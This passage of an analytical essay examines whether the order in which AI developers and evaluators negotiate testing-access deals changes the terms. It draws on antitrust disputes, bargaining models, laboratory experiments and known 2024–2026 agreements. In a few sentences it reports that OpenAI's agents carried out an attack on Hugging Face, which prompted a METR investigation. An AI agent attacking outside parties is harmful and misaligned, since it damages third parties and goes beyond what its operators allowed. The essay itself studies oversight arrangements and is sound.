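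Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only publicly released models in 2025 because they feared antitrust scrutiny, and that access to unreleased models and private safety research may face more legal uncertainty. If so, competition law can reduce the depth of access even in a deal between two parties. However, OpenAI sees no need for an antitrust waiver to work with its rivals on safety, according to the Deccan Chronicle (2026).

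American authorities have offered little recent guidance. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that on 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into possible new guidelines, and that they remain focused on rivals who share competitively sensitive information. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that Anthropic was among those who had asked for clearer rules on safety coordination.

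The dispute grew sharper in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called for rivals to be allowed to slow AI development together. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, gave his personal opinion that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. A lawsuit the same month accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). These disputes were about slowing development, not testing, but a cautious company lawyer might worry about any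 meeting between the same rivals.

Many antitrust specialists think existing law leaves enough room for joint safety work. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that developers can do more of this work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Department of Justice gives its view of a proposed arrangement in advance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

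The law also affects which kinds of bargaining are practical. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) compares schemes in which developers stop work after a model fails a safety test. Separate contracts between each developer and a shared auditor are more defensible than a formal pact among the developers, though still risky if one developer's failure obliges the others to stop. By the same reasoning, an evaluator with separate access agreements faces less legal risk than a group of rivals who settle their access terms together. The law would then discourage multilateral talks but leave open the choice between sequential and concurrent bilateral talks.

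It may discourage some two-party contracts as well. A developer that agrees to open its models only if a rival does the same has tied its conduct to the rival's, and such contracts could greatly change the effect of order in Münster and Reisinger's model. An evaluator that tells one developer what another accepted may also pass on sensitive information. If lawyers insist on secrecy, later partners will know less about earlier deals, and the order of the talks may matter less.

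### Governments and common standards

Governments can remove a partner from the talks, as the Trump administration tried to do when it asked American developers not to give the UK institute early access. Suppose a developer values testing by one government institute at 10 and by two at 16, and bargains with institute A before institute B. With equal power, A gets 4 if B is sure to be available and 5 if the government has already barred B. If there is a 50% chance that the government will bar B after the first talks end, A gets 4.5. The possibility of a ban on B helps A because it weakens the developer's fallback. Once B is barred, only A and the developer can negotiate, so there is no order to choose.

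Common standards, by contrast, settle terms before anyone bargains. The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to be protected from retaliation and to have access similar to that of highly privileged employees. It would allow only time-limited redactions, for a short list of reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property. It names work by Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early examples of AEF-1's adoption. Developers have also written common texts. OpenAI, for example, wrote shared protocols for its four embedded assessors and separate guidance on what a useful evaluation report should contain.

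The evaluators' standard has so far left much to negotiate. Transluce's chief executive signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity in September. Two months later, Transluce accepted less than employee-level access at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask it to remove any "non-public information", a broader category than the letter allows. Bak-Coleman also finds gaps in AEF-1 itself, such as an employment check that misses recent jobs and pending job offers.

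Requiring a minimum amount of access would reduce the effect of order. In the example where the parties negotiated only over weeks, sequential talks gave the evaluator 7.5 useful weeks and concurrent talks gave it 10. If every deal had to include at least 8 weeks, the first developer in a sequence would grant 8 and the second 9. Concurrent talks would still give 10, so the difference would shrink from 2.5 weeks to 1.

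Uniform terms can have the opposite effect if the first negotiation sets them. Suppose a developer deals with two evaluators, and each deal of *x* weeks is worth *x* to the evaluator and 10 − *x* to the developer, so this time every week is useful. If they bargain separately, each evaluator gets 5 weeks in any order. Now suppose that whatever the first evaluator negotiates also applies to the second. If the first refuses, the developer still gets 5 from a deal with the other. If it signs, the developer gets 2 × (10 − *x*), so its gain is 15 − 2*x*. The product *x*(15 − 2*x*) is highest at 3.75 weeks, so both evaluators get less than they would separately. The developer resists harder because it must also give the second evaluator every week it concedes to the first. With four evaluators, the same steps give about 2.3 weeks each. OpenAI's shared protocols would have this effect only if the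 first assessor's terms bound the other three.

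## Is there evidence that order has changed terms?

In a laboratory, researchers can change the order of the talks while keeping the parties and their payoffs the same, which nobody can do with real testing agreements. Experiments so far suggest that order can change who signs and who gains, though often not in the way theory predicts.

### One seller and two buyers

In *Naked exclusion in the lab*, Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011) tested a game much like Segal's example of exclusive dealing with 198 students at the University of Copenhagen. A seller can keep a more efficient rival out of the market by getting just one of two buyers to sign a promise not to buy from the rival. If neither buyer signs, the rival enters, each buyer earns 500 points and the seller earns 50. If at least one signs, the seller earns 500 minus what it pays for signatures, and each buyer earns 165 plus any payment.

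Each student played one version of the game 20 times, with changing partners. In the simultaneous versions, both buyers saw both offers and answered at the same time. In the sequential versions, the second buyer knew whether the first had signed.

| Version | Seller kept the rival out | Payments when it succeeded | Seller's profit | Buyers' combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once, same offer to both | 53% | 286 | 143 | 791 |
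| At once, offers may differ | 59% | 254 | 166 | 755 |
| One at a time, first offer public | 81% | 248 | 214 | 658 |
| One at a time, first offer secret | 74% | 261 | 194 | 693 |

The seller succeeded significantly more often when it approached the buyers in sequence, and hiding the first offer from the second buyer made no significant difference. In theory, as in Segal's example, a seller making take-it-or-leave-it offers in sequence should always succeed and pay almost nothing, because it could afford to buy the second signature if the first buyer refused. But the students playing first buyers almost never accepted less than 35, and those playing sellers offered them an average of about 185.

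Boone and colleagues point out that this is close to the result of Nash's rule with equal bargaining power. If the first buyer refuses, a deal with the second creates a gain of 115, which leaves the seller with 107.5. A deal with the first buyer therefore creates a gain of 392.5, and half of that is about 196. The rule matches the offers less closely after a refusal. It gives the second buyer 392.5, but sellers offered less than 280 on average.

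The standard model also wrongly predicts how concurrent talks compare with sequential ones. It assumes that each buyer takes the other's signature for granted, so both would sign for nothing and the seller would keep all 500, compared with about 304 in sequential talks. But the students playing sellers earned more in sequential talks. When both buyers answered at once, each could refuse in the hope that the other would too, and this often kept the market open. Boone and colleagues also ran simultaneous sessions with private offers, where passive beliefs imply that both buyers sign for nothing. Sellers paid less than when they had to make equal offers, but they did not succeed significantly more often.

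The effect of order was weaker in an earlier set of sessions, where the same students played the equal-offer version first and then one of the others. In those sessions, sequential offers helped the seller only if the first offer was secret. Boone and colleagues suspect that buyers who had already done well by refusing together were harder to split up. Evaluators or developers who have already negotiated with the same counterpart might behave the same way.

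### One buyer who needs two sellers

In land assembly, a buyer needs several neighbouring plots, which makes the plots complements. Swope, Wielgus and colleagues (2011), in *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem*, compared sequential with simultaneous bargaining between one buyer and two sellers. Sellers were more aggressive when they bargained in sequence rather than simultaneously. Talks also took longer and failed more often under contracts that did not depend on the buyer getting the other plot.

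In the earlier example with complements worth 6 and 16, the second partner got 5 and the first got 4. The working-paper version of *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-Assembly Problem* similarly predicts that the second seller should earn more under non-contingent contracts. In the laboratory, however, the first seller had the advantage under these contracts when either seller did, and most sellers said they would rather go first. Players lost nothing by delaying in this experiment, so it is a doubtful guide to talks held a few weeks before a model's release, when a stubborn tester may lose the chance to test.

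In *Fairness and Transparency in One-to-Many Bargaining with Complementarity*, Mak and Zwick (2024) let a buyer choose which of two sellers to approach. The sellers' items were worth $100 together, and a buyer who had only one when the game ended lost whatever it had paid. One seller earned $1 for every period it kept its item, and the other earned $5. The buyer should have started with the $1 seller, paid about $16, and then paid the other about $74. Buyers approached the $1 seller first only about half the time. When both deals closed, they paid that seller $24 to $30 on average and the other $41 to $43.

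The price a seller got did not depend significantly on whether its deal came first or second. Both deals closed in only 40–45% of games, although the theory predicted 90%. Mak and Zwick estimate that sellers considered a little under half of the deal's value to be their fair share, regardless of who else was still in the game. This may explain why order had so little effect on prices. In the models, order matters because bargainers work out what would happen if a deal fell through, and a seller who simply asks for half doesn't do that. Letting the sellers see each other's offers also made little difference. The experiment had no simultaneous version, so it tests the effect of a seller's place in the sequence but not the choice between sequential and simultaneous talks.

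*Procurement for Assembly Under Asymmetric Information* (Davis, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compares the two procedures for a manufacturer that buys two parts from different suppliers. Its theory predicts that, when the parties bargain back and forth, sequential talks raise the total profit and the first supplier's profit but lower the manufacturer's. The central party did better in sequence in the earlier example with complements, but everyone in that example knew what each deal was worth. The paper's experimental results matched the direction of many of the predictions. Manufacturers with roughly as much power as their suppliers weakly preferred simultaneous talks, while those with much more power preferred sequential ones. A developer in a strong bargaining position and an evaluator in a weak one might therefore want different procedures even if the deals were similar.

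### Good deals that two people fail to make

Most models of negotiation order also assume that two bargainers always reach a deal when one would benefit them both. Nieken and Schmitz (2023), in *Contracting under asymmetric information and externalities*, tested this with 320 students in Karlsruhe. Player A could carry out a project worth either 6 or −10 to A, with equal odds, and only A knew which. The project was worth a fixed amount to player B, either 14 or 24. Carrying it out therefore always benefited the pair as a whole, and B could pay A to do it. If they reached no agreement, A could still go ahead alone.

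Suppose B can make a single offer, and an offer of 10 always gets the project done. If B pays nothing, A still goes ahead half the time. If the project is worth 14 to B, paying 10 leaves B with 4, while paying nothing gives B an average of 7. If it is worth 24, paying 10 leaves B with 14, while paying nothing gives an average of 12. A larger externality should therefore make agreement easier.

The table shows how often A carried out the project when it was worth −10 to A, the case in which B has to pay.

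| Project's value to B | How they bargained | Theory | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Single offer | 0% | 9% |
| 24 | Single offer | 100% | 51% |
| 14 | Free chat and offers | At most 50% | 56% |
| 24 | Free chat and offers | Up to 100% | 69% |

With the larger externality, the players missed many deals that would have helped both of them. They improved with practice, and in the last four of the eight rounds, the rates for a value of 24 rose to 61% with a single offer and 81% with free chat. Agreement in the chats was more likely when A openly said the project would be costly and appealed to honesty and trust, and less likely when A talked about fairness.

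Each pair bargained in isolation, so the experiment cannot show an effect of order. It is still relevant to interpreting apparent order effects, because a missing deal may be an ordinary failure to agree rather than the result of talking to the wrong partner first. An evaluator faces a problem like B's if it does not know whether a developer would open its models anyway, for instance because the developer has already promised the government it would.

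### Hospitals, publishers and vaccines

Field studies support one premise of the order models, that similar parties can differ a great deal in bargaining power. Münster and Reisinger cite Grennan (2013, 2014), who found that bargaining ability explained most of the variation in the prices hospitals pay for medical devices. They also cite Karsten and colleagues (2022), who found that more skilled and experienced lawyers obtained better prices in company acquisitions, and De los Santos and colleagues (2026), who found large differences in power among the publishers that negotiate with Amazon and Barnes & Noble over e-books.

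These findings make an effect of order harder to detect, though none of them concerns order. In the earlier example with values of 10 and 16, going first in sequential talks was worth 1 to a developer with equal power. In concurrent talks, a developer with a power of 0.8 instead of 0.5 would get 4.8 instead of 3, a difference of 1.8. Anyone who compared an early deal with a late one without knowing each side's bargaining power could easily mistake an effect of power for an effect of order.

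The European Commission's vaccine purchases of 2020 show why it is hard to tell whether order changed terms. The Commission agreed on 300 million doses in its first deal, with AstraZeneca, 200 million in the next, with Johnson & Johnson, and 80 million in its last, with Moderna, after deals with BioNTech-Pfizer and CureVac. The smaller last order is consistent with vaccines being substitutes, so that each contract reduced the need for the next. But the makers also differed in price and production capacity, and the evidence on which vaccines worked changed during the purchases. Because the Commission bought the vaccines only once, even a perfect record of the contracts would not show what it would have obtained by negotiating with the makers at the same time.

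### Do the AI agreements fit the predictions?

Nobody appears to have published a study that applies these models to testing access or measures how the order of talks affected the terms. The known agreements allow a few rough comparisons, but two features of the theory limit what they can show.

In the bargaining models with binding deals and payments where each partner either signs or doesn't, the second partner gets the same from sequential talks as from concurrent ones, so any effect of the procedure is in the first partner's terms. Finding that effect requires knowing what the first developer or evaluator would have accepted if all the talks had run concurrently, and comparing its terms with the second's doesn't show this. The bargaining models with payments also often predict that order mainly affects the payments, especially when externalities are small. Public accounts of testing agreements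 describe the AI models covered, the weeks of access and the publication rights, but rarely the fees or informal promises.

The US AI Safety Institute described its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in the same words, although the terms may have differed. If the two developers had equal power and equal value to the institute, concurrent talks would have given them the same terms. Sequential talks would have given the first developer better terms than the second if the deals were substitutes, and worse terms if they were complements. The identical descriptions therefore seem to favour concurrent talks, but they are equally consistent with a government template or with the institute's lawyers copying the first agreement for the second company.

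The agreements that OpenAI announced in November 2026 went much further. A later partner might get more because earlier deals made refusal look bad. But over those two years the models became far more capable, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and six companies signed the White House accord. The testers were also different. Any of these differences could explain the deeper access, even if order had no effect.

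OpenAI is the central party in the talks with its four assessors. Transluce announced its agreement three days before OpenAI presented all four, so it may have settled first. Its staff get six weeks, while Apollo Research, which may have settled later, got four months. If Transluce did settle first and the order of the talks caused this difference, it would fit complements better than substitutes, since going first is a disadvantage with complements. The assessors bring different skills, and OpenAI might value each one's work more when it also has the others'.

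But a six-week pilot could also be a smaller job than Apollo Research's. Apollo Research said in December that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, so a comparison of the November terms may not describe the access either group actually gets.

The four assessors share a set of protocols, which is consistent with the first assessor's terms binding the rest and OpenAI bargaining harder over them as a result. But OpenAI may have written the protocols before the talks began, since it had already published its principles for assessors in September.

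In early 2026, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the same time. METR's later work with single companies had tighter limits in some respects, such as OpenAI's one-week window for the August investigation and Anthropic's redactions in November.

If refusing testing that its rivals accept makes a developer look careless, an evaluator should get better terms by approaching all the developers at once. METR's experience appears to fit this prediction, but its three projects had different purposes. OpenAI commissioned the August investigation after its own agents carried out an attack, which gave it legal reasons to control the scope. Anthropic feared that the November evidence would help competitors, which is much less of a concern with ordinary safety tests. The developers in the joint exercise also had to approve any non-public information that METR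 disclosed, so sharing a project did not remove their control over publication. METR may also have recruited those developers one by one rather than all at once.

**Anthropic before OpenAI.** METR's negotiations with Anthropic and OpenAI offer another comparison. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access at least a month before OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR, which was partly preliminary. If the earlier deal put pressure on OpenAI, OpenAI's terms should have moved towards Anthropic's, at least where the public could see the difference.

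OpenAI promised employee-like access in September, after Anthropic had said it would embed evaluators. The promise looks like a response to Anthropic, but METR and Redwood Research had published their findings on the Hugging Face attack weeks earlier, so OpenAI needed to reassure the public whatever Anthropic did. The November terms then fell short of the promise. Competitive pressure may have affected what OpenAI announced more than what it granted, but one company's behaviour over two months is weak evidence for that.

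In the earlier example with two institutes, the first gets 5 if a government has already barred the second and 4 if the second is sure to be available. The US institute's terms should therefore have worsened once the Trump administration withdrew its request that companies not share models with Britain, in October 2026. No public record compares the terms before and after. A comparison would also be hard to interpret, because the administration was pressing the companies to accept more oversight at home during the same months, which could have improved the institute's terms.

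The accord's deadline for hiring auditors, 31 December 2026, might produce a better comparison. Six companies have made the same promise and face the same government in the same month. If one evaluator signs with several of them and records when each set of terms became firm, researchers could compare the first deal with the last while the models and politics are nearly the same. The companies would still differ, and those that sign late would be closer to the deadline and more anxious to agree. An evaluator could reduce both problems by approaching the companies in random order and allowing each negotiation the same amount of time before its own deadline.
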